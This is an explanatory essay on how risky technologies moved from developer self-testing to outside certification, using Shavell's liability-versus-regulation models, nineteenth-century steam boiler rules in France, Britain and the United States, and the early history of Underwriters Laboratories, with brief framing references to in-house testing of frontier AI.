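# How Early Developers Tested Risky Technologies and How Public Certification Followed, from Steam Boilers to AI

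## What self-testing and public certification are

Self-testing means that the person or company developing a product tests it, and no outside party decides whether it passes. Many dangerous technologies began this way, which exposed people to the risks of products that no independent person had examined. The engineers who built the first high-pressure steam boilers tested them themselves, and the companies that now build frontier AI models, the most capable of their time, do much of the testing in-house. Certification is a formal statement by someone other than the developer that a product meets a stated standard. It becomes public when a government sets the standard, makes the statement, or forbids sale without it.

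### Who tests and who decides

A father who builds a treehouse and jumps on the platform before letting his children climb up is self-testing. Manufacturers do the same on a larger scale. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI), a private body that coordinates U.S. standards, calls this first-party testing, and its *U.S. Conformity Assessment System* treats it as a common part of factory work.

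In private certification, an outside organization that is not part of the government checks the product. A testing laboratory's mark on the base of a lamp is a familiar example. ANSI's *Conformity Assessment Approaches* uses "certification" in a strict sense that covers only third parties, and ANSI counts a laboratory as independent when it has no interest in the product's supplier and no interest as a user of the product. Makers need the mark only where buyers, insurers or laws require it. A shop may refuse to stock an unmarked lamp, but the maker can sell it elsewhere unless a law forbids it.

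Under self-certification, the maker declares that its product meets a public standard and the state checks afterwards. The United States regulates new cars this way. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road-safety agency, writes the standards, and each manufacturer certifies that its vehicles comply. According to NHTSA's *OVSC Mission*, the agency issues no approvals, stickers or certificates. Its staff buy new cars from dealerships, pick items of equipment at random from factories, distribution centres and shops, and send them to contract laboratories. A failure leads to an investigation, during which the manufacturer can examine the failed car and question the laboratory's staff. The investigation can end in a recall. The American Automotive Policy Council, which speaks for US carmakers, calls the term "self-certification" misleading because the government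 does test cars once they are on sale. The council is right about the testing, but the maker alone decides whether a car goes on sale.

Pre-market approval takes that decision away from the maker, who may not sell the product until a public authority has reviewed the evidence and approved it. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) places devices that sustain life, such as implanted pacemakers, or that present a potential unreasonable risk of injury, in its strictest class. FDA's *PMA Approvals* describes an approval as "in effect, a private license" to market one particular device. Aviation authorities use a variant called the type certificate, which approves a design once, so each aircraft built to that design only has to match it.

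Companies that make pacemakers do most of the testing, in laboratories, animals and humans, and FDA staff review the results. The FDA notes that it does some testing of its own on production lots of certain biological products, but the developer remains the main tester even under the most demanding regime. Regimes differ in who judges the results and whether they do so before or after the public uses the product.

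A third-party audit instead checks whether a developer's safety claims are accurate and whether its practices match what it says they are. The auditor is like an independent inspector who visits a restaurant kitchen to see whether the cooks keep the temperature log that the owner describes. The inspector may never taste the food, and may produce a list of findings without a pass or fail.

Finally, liability is the legal duty to pay for harm after it has happened. If I cut down a tree in my garden and it lands on my neighbour's garage, I pay for the garage. No one inspected my saw or approved my method beforehand. Such cases fall under tort law, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of Tort Law* describes as an institution that gives victims the opportunity to shift their losses to others. Insurance can also shift losses. Where neither works, the victim bears the loss.

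### Who bears the risk in the meantime

The developer may be the test subject, as when an inventor rides his own machine or swallows his own medicine. He is risking his own body, so he has no reason to cheat. The test can still be a bad one, because he may be wrong or merely lucky.

Users and workers, such as passengers, test pilots, boiler attendants and drug trial volunteers, are exposed to the product with some knowledge of its dangers. A worker who understands the danger can ask for higher wages or refuse the work, and a customer who understands it can demand a lower price or a guarantee, so the developer bears some of the cost of the risk. Passengers who have not been warned cannot make these demands.

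Bystanders neither built the technology nor chose to use it. A family living below a dam, for example, did not negotiate with its builder and cannot avoid the risk by declining to buy something. Bystanders depend for protection on the developer's conscience, the threat of a lawsuit, or rules that apply before any accident happens. The French boiler rules of 1823 are an early example of such rules.

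The same accident often harms developers, workers and bystanders, even though they did not share in the decision that led to it. For example, one explosion can kill an inventor, his stoker and a child in the street.

### Why developers test first, and why their verdict is suspect

Developers test a new technology first because at the beginning nobody else can. They know how it works, which parts caused trouble during development, and what a normal reading looks like. They also own the prototype and usually the only equipment that can put it under load. An outside inspector at this stage would have no standard to apply and no record of past failures to base one on.

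The developer also gains from a pass, which can bring sales or investment or end an expensive delay. Testing requires judgements about how many trials are enough, how harsh the conditions should be, and whether an odd result is a fault in the product or in the gauge, and a developer in a hurry can make each of them in its own favour without meaning to cheat. But a developer that expects to be in business for many years has good reason to find the faults before its customers do. How far a developer's interests differ from everyone else's depends largely on how much of the damage it would have to pay for.

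Suppose a test costs $1 million and exposes faults that the developer then repairs, cutting the chance of a $500 million accident from 2% to 1%. The expected damage falls from $10 million (2% of $500 million) to $5 million, so the test saves society $5 million on average, five times its cost.

Now suppose the developer would pay only a tenth of the damage, or $50 million. The test would lower its expected bill from $1 million to $500,000, but would cost $1 million, so the developer skips it. It can make this decision without lying or miscalculating. If an accident happens, the remaining $450 million falls on users, bystanders and their insurers, and nobody has budgeted for it. The test saves the developer money only if it expects to bear more than a fifth of the damage, or more than $100 million.

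### When liability is enough

In two 1984 articles, Steven Shavell, a professor of law and economics at Harvard, gave the standard explanation of why a developer would pay only a tenth. The less technical one, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (Shavell 1984), identified four considerations that bear on the choice between making people pay for harm and imposing rules beforehand: differences in knowledge between the authorities and private parties, the chance that the responsible party could not pay in full, the chance that it would never be sued, and the administrative costs of each method.

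The other article, *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), contains the mathematics, which Shavell had circulated the year before as *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation* (1983). A party spends an amount *x* on care. The probability of an accident, *p(x)*, falls as spending rises, and an accident does harm *h*. The best level of care for society is the one that minimizes the cost of care plus the expected harm:

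*x + p(x)h*

A party that faces only liability minimizes something smaller:

*x + p(x) · q · min{h, y}*

Here *q* is the probability that the victims sue and *y* is the party's assets. The developer in the example would skip the test if it were certain to be sued but owned only $50 million, if it were rich and had a one in ten chance of being sued, or if it owned $100 million and had an even chance of being sued. In each case, *q* times the smaller of *h* and *y* is $50 million.

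Economists call a developer "judgment-proof" if it cannot pay for all the harm it might cause. Once the possible harm exceeds its assets, greater harm does not add to what it can lose, so a firm with $50 million takes the same care over a $500 million accident as over a $5 billion one. Small companies are the most obvious examples, but Shavell points out that a large firm's potential for harm is also often great relative to its assets. Even a developer that can pay may escape a lawsuit, because victims may be unable to trace an illness to its source or may each have lost too little to make suing worthwhile.

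Rules made beforehand avoid both difficulties, because a developer must meet them whether or not it could pay for the harm or would be sued. But in the model the regulator cannot see how much harm each party might do, so it sets one standard for all, suited to the average risk. Parties that pose little danger then spend too much on care, and the most dangerous spend too little. If only one method is used, regulation is better when lawsuits are unlikely, assets are small, or the regulated parties closely resemble one another, and liability is better otherwise.

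Shavell illustrates this with imaginary parties whose accidents would cause between $10,000 and $100,000 of harm. Under regulation alone, the best rule would require each party to spend $86.12 on care. The results change as the threat of liability weakens.

| Assets | Chance of suit | Better method if used alone | Best required spending when both apply | Parties that the requirement forces to do more |
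|---|---|---|---|---|
| $80,000 | 90% | Liability | $70 | Those posing less than about $13,000 of harm |
| $70,000 | 65% | Liability | $76 | Those posing less than about $31,000 of harm |
| $60,000 | 50% | Regulation | $86.12 | All |

In the first two rows, the best policy uses both methods. The regulator can set a lower standard because fear of lawsuits leads the more dangerous parties to exceed it. In the last row, that fear is too weak to make anyone exceed the standard, so liability adds nothing. Liability alone would be enough if victims always sued and parties could always pay. It also has a cost advantage that the model omits, since courts are needed only when harm occurs, while inspectors must be paid even when it doesn't.

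The examples fit these conditions fairly well. I know more than any official about the tree in my garden, I can probably afford to replace a garage, and my neighbour can easily work out who is responsible. Hotel fires, dam collapses and nuclear accidents can cost many times what the responsible parties own, and the harm from asbestos or a drug's side effects may take years to appear. Governments regulate the activities that create these risks. Shavell tentatively suggests that this division is roughly rational, but grants that interest groups also shape the law.

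A new technology may carry dangers that neither its developer nor the government has yet discovered. The basic model does not cover this case, because it assumes that each party knows how much harm it could do. In an extension, the regulator knows something about the danger that the parties do not, and regulation can correct them if they badly underestimate the risk, but every relevant fact is still known to someone. When nobody knows of a danger, the developer will take too little care even if it is rich and certain to be sued, and a regulator would not know what standard to write. Besides helping to prevent the next accident, testing produces the knowledge needed to set a sensible rule or insurance premium.

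### A sequence to test

In a common account, societies bring a dangerous technology under control in four steps. First, developers run their own tests. Engineers, trade bodies or insurers then turn experience into voluntary standards. After serious accidents, the state makes inspection compulsory. Finally, nobody may sell the product without approval.

The order is plausible because each step needs knowledge from the previous one and responds to one of its failures. Medical devices in the United States fit at least the last part of this order. Companies were already selling many of them when Congress passed the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, and FDA rules gave makers of older high-risk devices at least 30 months after final classification to apply for approval.

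Cars fit this pattern less well, because the United States has had compulsory standards and government checks for more than half a century without requiring approval before sale. According to NHTSA, the first federal standard, for seat belts, took effect on 1 March 1967, and random compliance testing began the following year. In a December 2020 notice, NHTSA (2020) restated the rule that the manufacturer or distributor certifies compliance.

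The four steps are therefore a hypothesis. A technology that skipped a step, went through the steps in another order or stopped halfway would be evidence against it. The choice of cases could also bias the result, because anyone who looks only at products that now need approval will find that approval came last. Shavell's argument suggests instead that the regime depends less on a technology's age than on whether its developers can pay for the harm they cause, whether victims can trace that harm to them, and who understands the risk. If so, a technology could remain under self-certification indefinitely or need approval from the start.

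## Steam boilers: France, Britain and the United States

A steam boiler is a closed vessel in which a fire turns water into steam to push an engine's piston. At the start of the nineteenth century, Britain's leading engine maker was James Watt's firm, Boulton and Watt, which used steam at only a few pounds per square inch above atmospheric pressure. Richard Trevithick, an engineer from the Cornish mines, used steam at 40 pounds or more. His engines were smaller and cheaper than Watt's, but a boiler that burst at that pressure could demolish a building.

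### Trevithick's tests and the Greenwich explosion

In August 1802 Trevithick tested an engine at Coalbrookdale in Shropshire in front of local engineers. His letter about the trial appears in *Life of Richard Trevithick*, by his son Francis. He started the engine at about 50 pounds per square inch and let the pressure climb to 145, when it became so hard to manage that he stopped to fit a cock in the exhaust pipe. The engineers had wrongly predicted that the boiler could not keep up its pressure for five minutes. Trevithick planned to keep increasing the load until the engine's packing burned or blew out. He wrote that he could have sold fifty engines there in a day.

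The trial showed that the boiler could take the pressure while Trevithick stood beside it, but not what would happen when an apprentice was in charge. On 8 September 1803 another of his engines exploded at Greenwich, where builders were using it to drain the foundations of a tide mill. Trevithick inspected the wreck and described it in a letter three weeks later. The boiler was a cast-iron globe 6 feet across and about an inch thick, with the fire directly against the iron. On the Sunday before the explosion it had become red-hot and its joints had burnt, but the builders kept it running. The boy who minded it then went off to catch eels, leaving the safety valve fastened shut. A labourer noticed the engine racing and stopped it without freeing the valve, so the steam had no way out. The explosion killed three men at once and fatally injured a fourth. A piece of the boiler weighing about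 250 kilograms flew more than 100 metres.

In response, Trevithick promised never again to let the fire touch cast iron, and to fit two safety valves and a mercury gauge. If a valve stuck, the steam would blow the mercury out and escape through the gauge. He also enclosed a safety valve so that nobody could add weight to it, and plugged a hole in the boiler with lead, which would melt and release the steam if the water ran low. It is unclear whether he thought of these two devices before or after the explosion. According to a local historian's account, *Trevithick boiler explosion East Greenwich* (2024), *The Times* drew a similar lesson about valves that workmen could stop, and told its readers that Watt's engines would not explode in this way.

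Boulton and Watt then tried to persuade Parliament to stop the new engines, according to Trevithick's account in February 1804. A Welsh ironmaster who was backing Trevithick went to London to oppose them, and the government instead ordered engineers from Woolwich and the Admiralty to test the strength of the materials and check that steam could escape through the gauge if someone fastened the valve down. Trevithick is a poor witness to his rivals' motives, but everyone in the dispute had a stake in the outcome. Boulton and Watt were losing sales, and the Admiralty had told Trevithick that it intended to buy several of his engines.

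Crews and labourers were the first to suffer when boilers failed. In 1816 the American steamboat *Washington* burst a boiler on a trial run in Ohio, killing several of its crew, according to Invention & Technology's *The Future Of An Explosion*. As steamboats spread, explosions also killed or injured passengers and people who had never boarded the boat. *The Practical Engineers' Rebellion* (Bernhardt, 2008) describes the explosion of the *Knoxville* at a New Orleans wharf in December 1850, when one of its boilers passed through the cabin of a neighbouring boat and landed in the ladies' cabin of another.

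### France regulates before its first accident

At the start of the 1820s France had only about two hundred steam engines, and none had yet caused an accident. Fressoz, in *The Political Economy of Safety Standards*, traces the French rules to a quarrel among wealthy Parisians. Industrialists wanted to run engines in the city, but their neighbours feared explosions and falling property values. In 1823 the interior minister, who had heard about explosions in England and the United States, decided to ban high-pressure engines near homes. Industrialists protested, and the government asked the Academy of Sciences for a compromise. The Academy's commission included the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace and the physicist André-Marie Ampère. The resulting rules made the engines safer and gave their owners official permission to run them in towns.

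The royal ordinance of 29 October 1823 covered boilers working at more than two atmospheres. Each needed two safety valves, one within the stoker's reach and one under a locked grille, and the head of the works kept the key. Each also needed two fusible plates, discs of an alloy chosen to melt at a set temperature. Steam gets hotter as its pressure rises, so the right plate melts and opens a hole before the pressure becomes dangerous. The commission assumed that workers caused most accidents and tried to limit their control. Those limits would have addressed the problems of the boy and the wedged valve at Greenwich, but would not have stopped the builders from continuing to use a burnt boiler.

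France also tested every boiler. Under the official guidance, the *Seconde instruction relative à l'exécution de l'ordonnance royale du 29 octobre 1823*, a high-pressure boiler could not be sold until it had passed a hydraulic press test and been stamped. In this test, an engineer fills the boiler with water and pumps in more until the pressure exceeds the working level. Water stores little energy when compressed, so a weak boiler leaks or cracks instead of exploding. A state mining engineer in each *département* checked the boilers and inspected them again every year. France introduced this pre-sale approval while the technology was still rare.

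The French government had required the test before it knew how to carry it out. The *Circulaire, du 19 mai 1825, à MM. les Préfets des départemens*, sent to local governors with the guidance, explained that the guidance had been delayed by a year and a half because the test and the fusible plates raised serious scientific questions that required many precise experiments.

In 1828 the government set the minimum thickness of a boiler by formula, which Fressoz believes was the first equation to define the legal shape of a technical object:

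*t = 0.018d(n − 1) + 3*

Here *t* is the thickness of the plate in millimetres, *d* is the boiler's diameter in centimetres and *n* is its maximum working pressure in atmospheres. The formula subtracts one atmosphere because the outside air presses on the boiler with that much pressure. Fressoz does not state the units of length, but a Belgian rule in an engineers' *Pocketbook of Useful Formulæ* confirms them. The rule requires 0.0216 inches of plate per foot of diameter and atmosphere of effective pressure, plus 0.12 inches. These values convert to almost exactly the French figures.

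A boiler 1 metre across and working at 5 atmospheres therefore needed 0.018 × 100 × 4 + 3 = 10.2 millimetres of plate. Most of this was a safety margin, because the French used a safety factor of ten, so a new boiler should burst only at ten times its working pressure. (Fressoz writes ten times the "theoretical breaking point", which must be a slip, since no boiler could survive that.) The stress in the wall of a cylinder is the pressure times the diameter, divided by twice the thickness. Without the fixed 3 millimetres, the plate would be 7.2 millimetres thick and carry a stress of about 28 megapascals, roughly a tenth of what breaks wrought iron. The extra 3 millimetres allowed for rust, and engineers who saw a boiler only once a year had good reason to want it thick enough to survive neglect.

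Many practical men disliked the scheme. The Société Industrielle de Mulhouse, an industrialists' society in Alsace, refused to apply the 1828 decree strictly, because nobody could check whether a locked valve had stuck. An engineering school's manual of 1830 complained that owners who complied gained legal protection, although most accidents came from poor maintenance. Enginemen also objected to devices that took control away from them. One steamboat mechanic said captains had ordered him to do things he knew were dangerous, and argued that he should have the right to refuse.

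### Britain leaves boilers to owners and insurers

Britain had thousands of boilers by 1817, when Parliament considered a safety standard for steamboats after a fatal explosion in London. A parliamentary committee favoured wrought-iron boilers, inspections, pressure tests and two safety valves, but the bill failed. By Fressoz's account, Britain did not regulate steamboat boilers until 1852 or industrial boilers until 1902. A standard that applied to existing boilers would have been impractical, and one that exempted them would have given their owners an unfair advantage. France could act early partly because it was less industrialized.

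British industrialists also objected in principle. They regarded inspection as a violation of private property and expected any fixed rule to become obsolete as engines improved. They knew far more about boilers than the scientists who would write the rules, as members of the Royal Society admitted to Parliament. They also argued that owners already had every reason to prevent explosions, which would destroy their capital and reputation.

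The argument about knowledge was strong, and Shavell gives it as one of his reasons for preferring liability. The argument about self-interest was weaker, because the owner did not bear the full loss when an explosion killed a stoker or ruined a neighbour's house.

After several decades of explosions, the threat of regulation persuaded some owners to act. In 1854 a group of Manchester industrialists led by the engineer William Fairbairn founded the Manchester Steam Users Association. Members received five visits a year from a qualified engineer and advice on saving coal. The association recommended a safety factor of five, half the French figure, because Fairbairn thought the quality of the metal mattered more than its thickness. He refused to offer insurance, fearing that owners who expected compensation would become careless.

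The association never attracted many members, and in the 1860s it looked after fewer than 2,000 boilers. Its chief engineer had left in 1859 to help found the Steam Boiler Insurance Company, which by 1865 covered more than 10,000. Competitors followed, and by the 1880s insurers covered about half of Britain's roughly 100,000 boilers. They based premiums on a boiler's size and, above all, its age, because they thought wear caused most explosions.

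Fairbairn's fear proved largely unfounded because the insurers sold inspection as well as compensation. The Steam Boiler Insurance Company charged 17 shillings a year to inspect a boiler and only 3 shillings to insure it. Its engineers tracked corrosion and proposed repairs. The insurers also lobbied legislators to make owners legally responsible for explosions, since a liable owner was more likely to buy a policy. French mining engineers had the opposite incentive. An explosion in a boiler they had inspected reflected badly on them, and their reports often blamed the workers.

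### How the two systems compared

Fressoz finds that about 6 in every 10,000 boilers exploded each year in both France and Britain in the 1860s. Among British boilers inspected by insurers, the rate was about 2 in 10,000. The insurers inspected each boiler five times a year, including once from the inside. French mining engineers inspected boilers once a year, only from the outside, and mostly checked that the required devices were present.

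This comparison probably makes the insurers look somewhat better than they were. Owners who bought insurance may have been more careful to begin with, and insurers could refuse bad boilers. The number of boilers in Britain is also uncertain because nobody counted them, and Fressoz gives both 80,000 and 90,000 for the 1860s. But the national explosion rate fell from the 1870s as inspection spread. Selection cannot easily explain that fall, because moving the safest boilers into the insured group would not have changed the national rate.

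| Country | Explosions per 10,000 boilers, 1882–92 | Deaths per 10,000 boilers, 1882–92 |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| France | 4.8 | 4.7 |
| United Kingdom | 4.9 | 2.4 |
| United States | 20 | 29 |

The British average combined very different rates for insured and uninsured boilers. If insured boilers still exploded at a rate of 2 per 10,000 in the 1880s, the uninsured half must have exploded at about 8 per 10,000. A British worker's safety depended on whether his employer had bought a policy, whereas the French standard set a minimum for everyone. A minimum standard made more difference in gas lighting, which France regulated at about the same time. Some London gasworks stored gas in huge sacks or old beer barrels, while the first Paris works used guide rods and non-combustible materials.

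France had abandoned much of its system by the time of the figures in the table. Industrialists blamed the thickness rule for slowing the spread of steam. The government had already delegated much of the inspection to them, as aviation regulators later did to manufacturers' employees. A decree of January 1865 abolished both the thickness requirement and the annual visit by a mining engineer. In 1880 the state again required a yearly internal and external inspection but did not specify who should carry it out. By the early twentieth century, owners' associations modelled on Manchester's inspected about 30% of France's 100,000 boilers.

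Little evidence supported the complaint about thickness. French makers told an official inquiry that their British rivals sold boilers 30% to 40% more cheaply, but they attributed the difference to the price of coal and metal and the larger scale of British workshops. The formula may even have encouraged an invention, because it allowed narrower tubes to have thinner walls. At 5 atmospheres, a tube 10 centimetres across needed a wall only 3.7 millimetres thick. After 1850 the French engineer Julien Belleville developed a boiler that heated water inside such tubes and advertised it as explosion-proof. The Royal Navy was buying his boilers for its cruisers in the 1890s.

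### The Franklin Institute looks for causes

American steamboats used high-pressure steam, and their engineers were hastily trained, some in apprenticeships of only three months. In February 1830 the *Helen McGregor* exploded at Memphis and killed perhaps sixty people. Congress asked the Treasury Secretary, Samuel Ingham, to find a remedy. Steamboat owners told his investigators that explosions were none of the government's business. Ingham then read in a newspaper that the Franklin Institute, a Philadelphia society for the mechanical arts, was already studying the problem but had no money for experiments. He offered to pay for them, and the programme, which cost about $1,500, became the first private research that the federal government had funded.

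Alexander Dallas Bache, a scientist and great-grandson of Benjamin Franklin, supervised the work. One committee built a glass boiler 14 inches long, so its members could watch the water, and an iron one 3 feet long inside a brick furnace. Both had thermometers and gauges. According to Invention & Technology, the committee used the boilers to test the explanations people then gave.

The committee injected water into hot, dry steam and found that the pressure fell, and that it fell further the more water they added. This ruled out the belief, held by many engineers, that water entering an overheated boiler flashed into steam so violently that it burst the boiler. The experiments also ruled out the theory that the heat split water into hydrogen and oxygen, which then exploded. The committee then took a boiler to an abandoned quarry and raised the pressure gradually until it exploded, showing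 that a boiler could burst without the sudden rise in pressure that western steamboat men thought necessary.

The committee also examined the fusible plates that French law required. Steam pressure could squeeze some of the metals out of the alloy, which changed its melting point and made the plate unreliable. Bache proposed enclosing the alloy in a metal tube that would transmit heat but not pressure. A second committee measured how iron and copper weakened at high temperatures. Its chairman, Walter Johnson, had to design the testing machine himself.

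The reports of 1836 and 1837 gave Congress specific standards for boilers and crews, and recommended inspection and penalties. Few people on the rivers read the reports. The Institute printed only 500 separate copies of the explosion report. In 1849 the Commissioner of Patents published long extracts in an edition of 10,000, but the old ideas survived. In 1860 Benjamin Crawford, the federal steamboat inspector for a district that included Pittsburgh, said an explosion in the city had happened because water foamed over overheated iron and turned to steam too fast, an explanation close to the flash theory.

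### The Acts of 1838 and 1852

Congress acted on the Institute's recommendations only after another disaster. On 25 April 1838 the *Moselle*, one of the fastest boats on the western rivers, exploded near Cincinnati. Estimates of the death toll range from 81 to nearly 200. The House of Representatives, which had resisted a Senate bill, passed it within months. White (2019) argues in *Blood and Steam* that fear of sudden, random death explains the change better than any new belief in regulation.

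The Act of 1838 required inspection twice a year but gave inspectors no criteria to apply and almost no means of stopping a boat that failed. An inspector's only income was the $5 that owners paid for each visit, so a strict inspector risked losing customers. Many inspections were perfunctory and some were fraudulent. An inspector who only looked at a boiler could miss a weakness that a pressure test would reveal.

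In the Act, Congress also tried to strengthen liability by treating an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless he could show otherwise. This should have made it much easier for victims to sue, but few did, partly because they could not have collected damages from many steamboat owners.

The Act of 1852 set up a federal Steamboat Inspection Service and paid for inspections out of public funds. Each year inspectors filled the boilers of passenger boats with water and tested them at one and a half times their working pressure, which could not exceed 110 pounds per square inch. The Act also required a locked safety valve, an adequate water supply and iron plates stamped with their quality. Inspectors could order repairs at any time, and they licensed engineers and pilots. At the owners' urging, Congress dropped the rule that treated an explosion as evidence of negligence.

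Crawford reported in Scientific American's *Cause of Boiler Explosions* that in the year to September 1860 his district inspected 205 steamboats, found 11 defective boilers and revoked or refused 30 licences, mostly because of drinking. No boat it had inspected exploded. Crawford was defending his own department, and a single year without explosions is weak evidence that inspections prevented them, but the 11 defective boilers are direct evidence that inspections caught faults.

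Regulators also made mistakes. The Treasury pressed boat owners to install the Evans safety guard, which used a fusible alloy to warn of an overheated boiler, and by 1855 hundreds of boats carried one. The guard had come out of the government's own scientific programme, but it apparently worked badly, and the men who ran the engines called it "humbug". According to Bernhardt, their resistance ended its use by the early 1860s.

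### Did regulation make steamboats safer?

In 1966 the historian John G. Burke told this story as one of progress. In his account, self-interest failed to protect the public, deaths mounted, and public outcry and scientific evidence gradually overcame the country's resistance to regulation. Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi (1994), in *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux*, objected that Burke had never shown that the unregulated system was failing. Counts of explosions could not show whether it was, because river traffic was growing very fast. They therefore combined corrected lists of explosions on the western rivers with estimates of the miles travelled by passengers and crew to calculate rates of explosions and deaths per mile.

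| Year | Person-miles (millions) | Explosions per million person-miles | Explosions | Deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1825 | 50 | 0.0795 | 4 | 30 |
| 1838 | 594 | 0.0236 | 14 | 282 |
| 1852 | 2,036 | 0.0079 | 16 | 238 |
| 1853 | 2,295 | 0.0022 | 5 | 10 |
| 1860 | 2,777 | 0.0022 | 6 | 111 |

Newspaper readers could learn of four times as many explosions in 1852 as in 1825, although the rate per mile had fallen by nine-tenths. Langlois and colleagues attribute the earlier decline to many small improvements. One was the "doctor pump", which came into wide use shortly before 1852 and kept supplying the boiler with water when the boat was still. Older pumps ran off the main engine, so they stopped whenever the boat did, while the fire kept burning. This helps to explain why most explosions happened at or near docks.

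To separate the effect of the laws from this trend, the economists ran a regression on the yearly explosion rate, allowing for the passage of time, the age of the fleet and how crowded the boats were. The Act of 1838 had no detectable effect, but their estimate implies that the Act of 1852 led to about 65% fewer explosions per mile, and about 83% fewer deaths, than the trend alone would have produced. When they pretended that the 1852 Act had begun in 1848 or 1850, the effect disappeared.

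They also projected the earlier trend forward as if Congress had done nothing. The projected rate was 0.0095 explosions per million person-miles for 1853, more than four times the actual rate, and 0.0037 for 1860, when the actual rate was 0.0022. Over the eight years, the projected rates imply about 131 explosions without the Act, compared with the 47 that happened.

These figures come from a first draft and depend on estimated mileage. A statistical test for a break between the two periods also contains a sign error. The reported value is 5.31, but the draft's own numbers give about 3.9, which is still above the threshold of 2.71. A more serious problem is that doctor pumps, glass water gauges and wrought-iron boiler heads were all spreading around 1850, so the regression's estimate of the Act's effect may include part of theirs.

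Even so, the study supports Burke on the most important point for policy, because explosions fell sharply after a law introduced a real test and independent inspectors. Contrary to his account, however, owners and engineers had already been making boilers safer for decades without federal compulsion. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that the government's research may have saved more lives than its rules. That is possible, but their regression includes no measure of research, so it cannot show which saved more.

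### Boilers on land

Crawford ended his 1860 account by asking for a similar law for boilers on land. Congress had clear authority over navigable rivers, which the Supreme Court had confirmed in 1824, but factory boilers had no national safety standards for the rest of the century. The Hartford company, an American boiler insurer founded in the 1860s, sold inspection and insurance together, as the British firms did. According to Fressoz, it attracted too few customers to reduce the national risk as the British firms had. American boilers in the 1880s exploded about four times as often as British ones, partly because many were poorly made and ran unsupervised in remote sawmills.

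In 1914, nearly a century after the French ordinance, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers (ASME) published rules for building stationary boilers. ASME was a private society, so its code had no legal force of its own. American fire insurers were already using their own laboratory to test electrical goods.

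## Electrical goods and the insurers' test laboratory

When electric lighting came into use in the United States in the 1880s, few people were qualified to judge whether it was safe. According to Underwriters Laboratories' *Engineering Progress* (2016), Thomas Edison lit a Manhattan lithographer's premises in 1881, and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) set up its electrical engineering course the following year. For some time, almost nobody in the industry had comparable laboratory training. Makers decided for themselves whether a switch or wire was fit to sell, and householders could not see whether the wire insulation inside their walls was breaking down.

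If the wire started a fire, the owner lost the house and the fire insurer paid whatever the policy covered. The maker often escaped liability because a fire tends to destroy the evidence of what started it. The maker therefore fits Shavell's case of a party that victims are unlikely to sue. Insurers could pass their losses on through higher premiums, but to set those premiums they needed to know how dangerous the goods were. *A Symbol of Safety* (Brearley, 1923), a book copyrighted by the laboratory it describes, points out that an insurer that overestimated the danger overcharged the public, while one that underestimated it might be unable to pay claims.

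### Merrill's laboratory

William Merrill, an MIT graduate, worked as an electrical inspector for the Boston Board of Fire Underwriters, an association of insurers. He proposed that the Board test electrical equipment before makers released it to the public, but the Board turned him down. In 1893 he went to Chicago to inspect the wiring of the World's Columbian Exposition, where builders had run miles of cable close to façades of plaster and jute. Insurers had considered refusing to cover the fair, and Merrill's inspections helped persuade them to insure it.

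Merrill then set up a laboratory on the third floor of a fire patrol station, with a bench, a table and about $350 worth of equipment. UL Research Institutes' *Our History* records that two regional insurers' organizations paid for it. Some manufacturers he had met at the fair also supported him because they wanted a way to confirm that their products were safe.

Merrill issued his first report on 24 March 1894, on an asbestos paper whose maker claimed it was fireproof and nonabsorbent. Merrill could not make the paper burn, but he found that it absorbed water and rejected it as an insulating material. The next year his small team completed 75 tests on a budget of $3,000.

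The National Board of Fire Underwriters, the insurers' national association, began contributing money to the laboratory, which incorporated in 1901 as Underwriters' Laboratories (UL). Its charter allowed it to contract with manufacturers and recommend their appliances to insurers. James and Chase Malackowski, who run an AI assurance company, wrote in The Korea Times in 2026 that UL rested on the premise that a manufacturer's assurance about its own product is not evidence. The insurers also had a more practical motive, because they paid for fire damage.

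### How a product won the label

In 1898 the laboratory published its first list of approved electrical fittings, according to Wernick's *Underwriters Laboratories, Inc.* Buyers could learn from a list that a sample had passed, but not whether the item in the shop matched it. The 1903 fire at Chicago's Iroquois Theatre showed how little some safety products were worth. Merrill said the maker of the theatre's extinguishers had put ten cents' worth of baking soda in a five-cent tin tube and sold it for $3. UL Research Institutes' *Lessons Learned From Chicago's Tragic Iroquois Theatre Fire* names these useless extinguishers as one reason UL started its label service in 1906.

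A manufacturer that wanted the label sent UL a description of its device, and UL told it how many samples to submit. One was usually enough for a large machine, but UL tested 150 or more sprinkler heads of each type to see whether they behaved alike. In 1916 the average test took a month.

The engineers worked from a written standard for each class of goods. UL Standards & Engagement's *Working for a Safer World, Building on 120 Years of Progress* (2023) dates the first standard, for tin-clad fire doors, to 1903. By 1923 the standard for sprinklers alone was about 30,000 words. The engineers also treated products roughly in the tests, because careless people would use them. They operated a batch of switches 6,000 times, and they hammered sprinklers and threw them onto cement floors.

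Brearley gives the pass conditions for one size of chemical extinguisher:

| What the engineers measured | Result needed to pass |
|---|---|
| Range of the stream | 30 to 35 feet |
| Duration of the stream | 60 to 65 seconds |
| Maximum pressure | 85 to 100 pounds per square inch |
| Reaction to litmus paper | Not acid |

These extinguishers mixed acid with soda to make the gas that drove the water out, so an acidic stream meant that some acid had not reacted. Anyone with a tape measure, a watch, a gauge and litmus paper could repeat the test. The Iroquois extinguishers would have failed it because they held only powder.

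About half of the products submitted passed. The engineers' report then went to a council of outside experts, many of them insurance underwriters, who had to agree with its conclusions. The electrical council had 48 members. If the council agreed, a UL engineer visited the factory to check that it could make the product in quantity. UL wrote a handbook of checks for the local inspector and gave the manufacturer a copy. It released the first labels only after the inspector had checked the first lot of goods against the handbook. The manufacturer could not change the design afterwards, even to improve it, without consulting UL.

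Inspectors then visited the factory regularly. They preferred to come when goods were ready for shipment, so a manufacturer could often expect them, though Brearley says they came "sometimes by surprise". For fire hose, the inspector watched as the factory pressure-tested every 50-foot length, at 400 pounds per square inch for the thicker kinds. Inspectors could not have watched every product this closely, because by 1922 UL was issuing 50 million labels a month and had about 250 outside inspectors, or about 2.4 million labels a year for each inspector. Most labelled goods must have been shipped on the basis of the maker's own checks.

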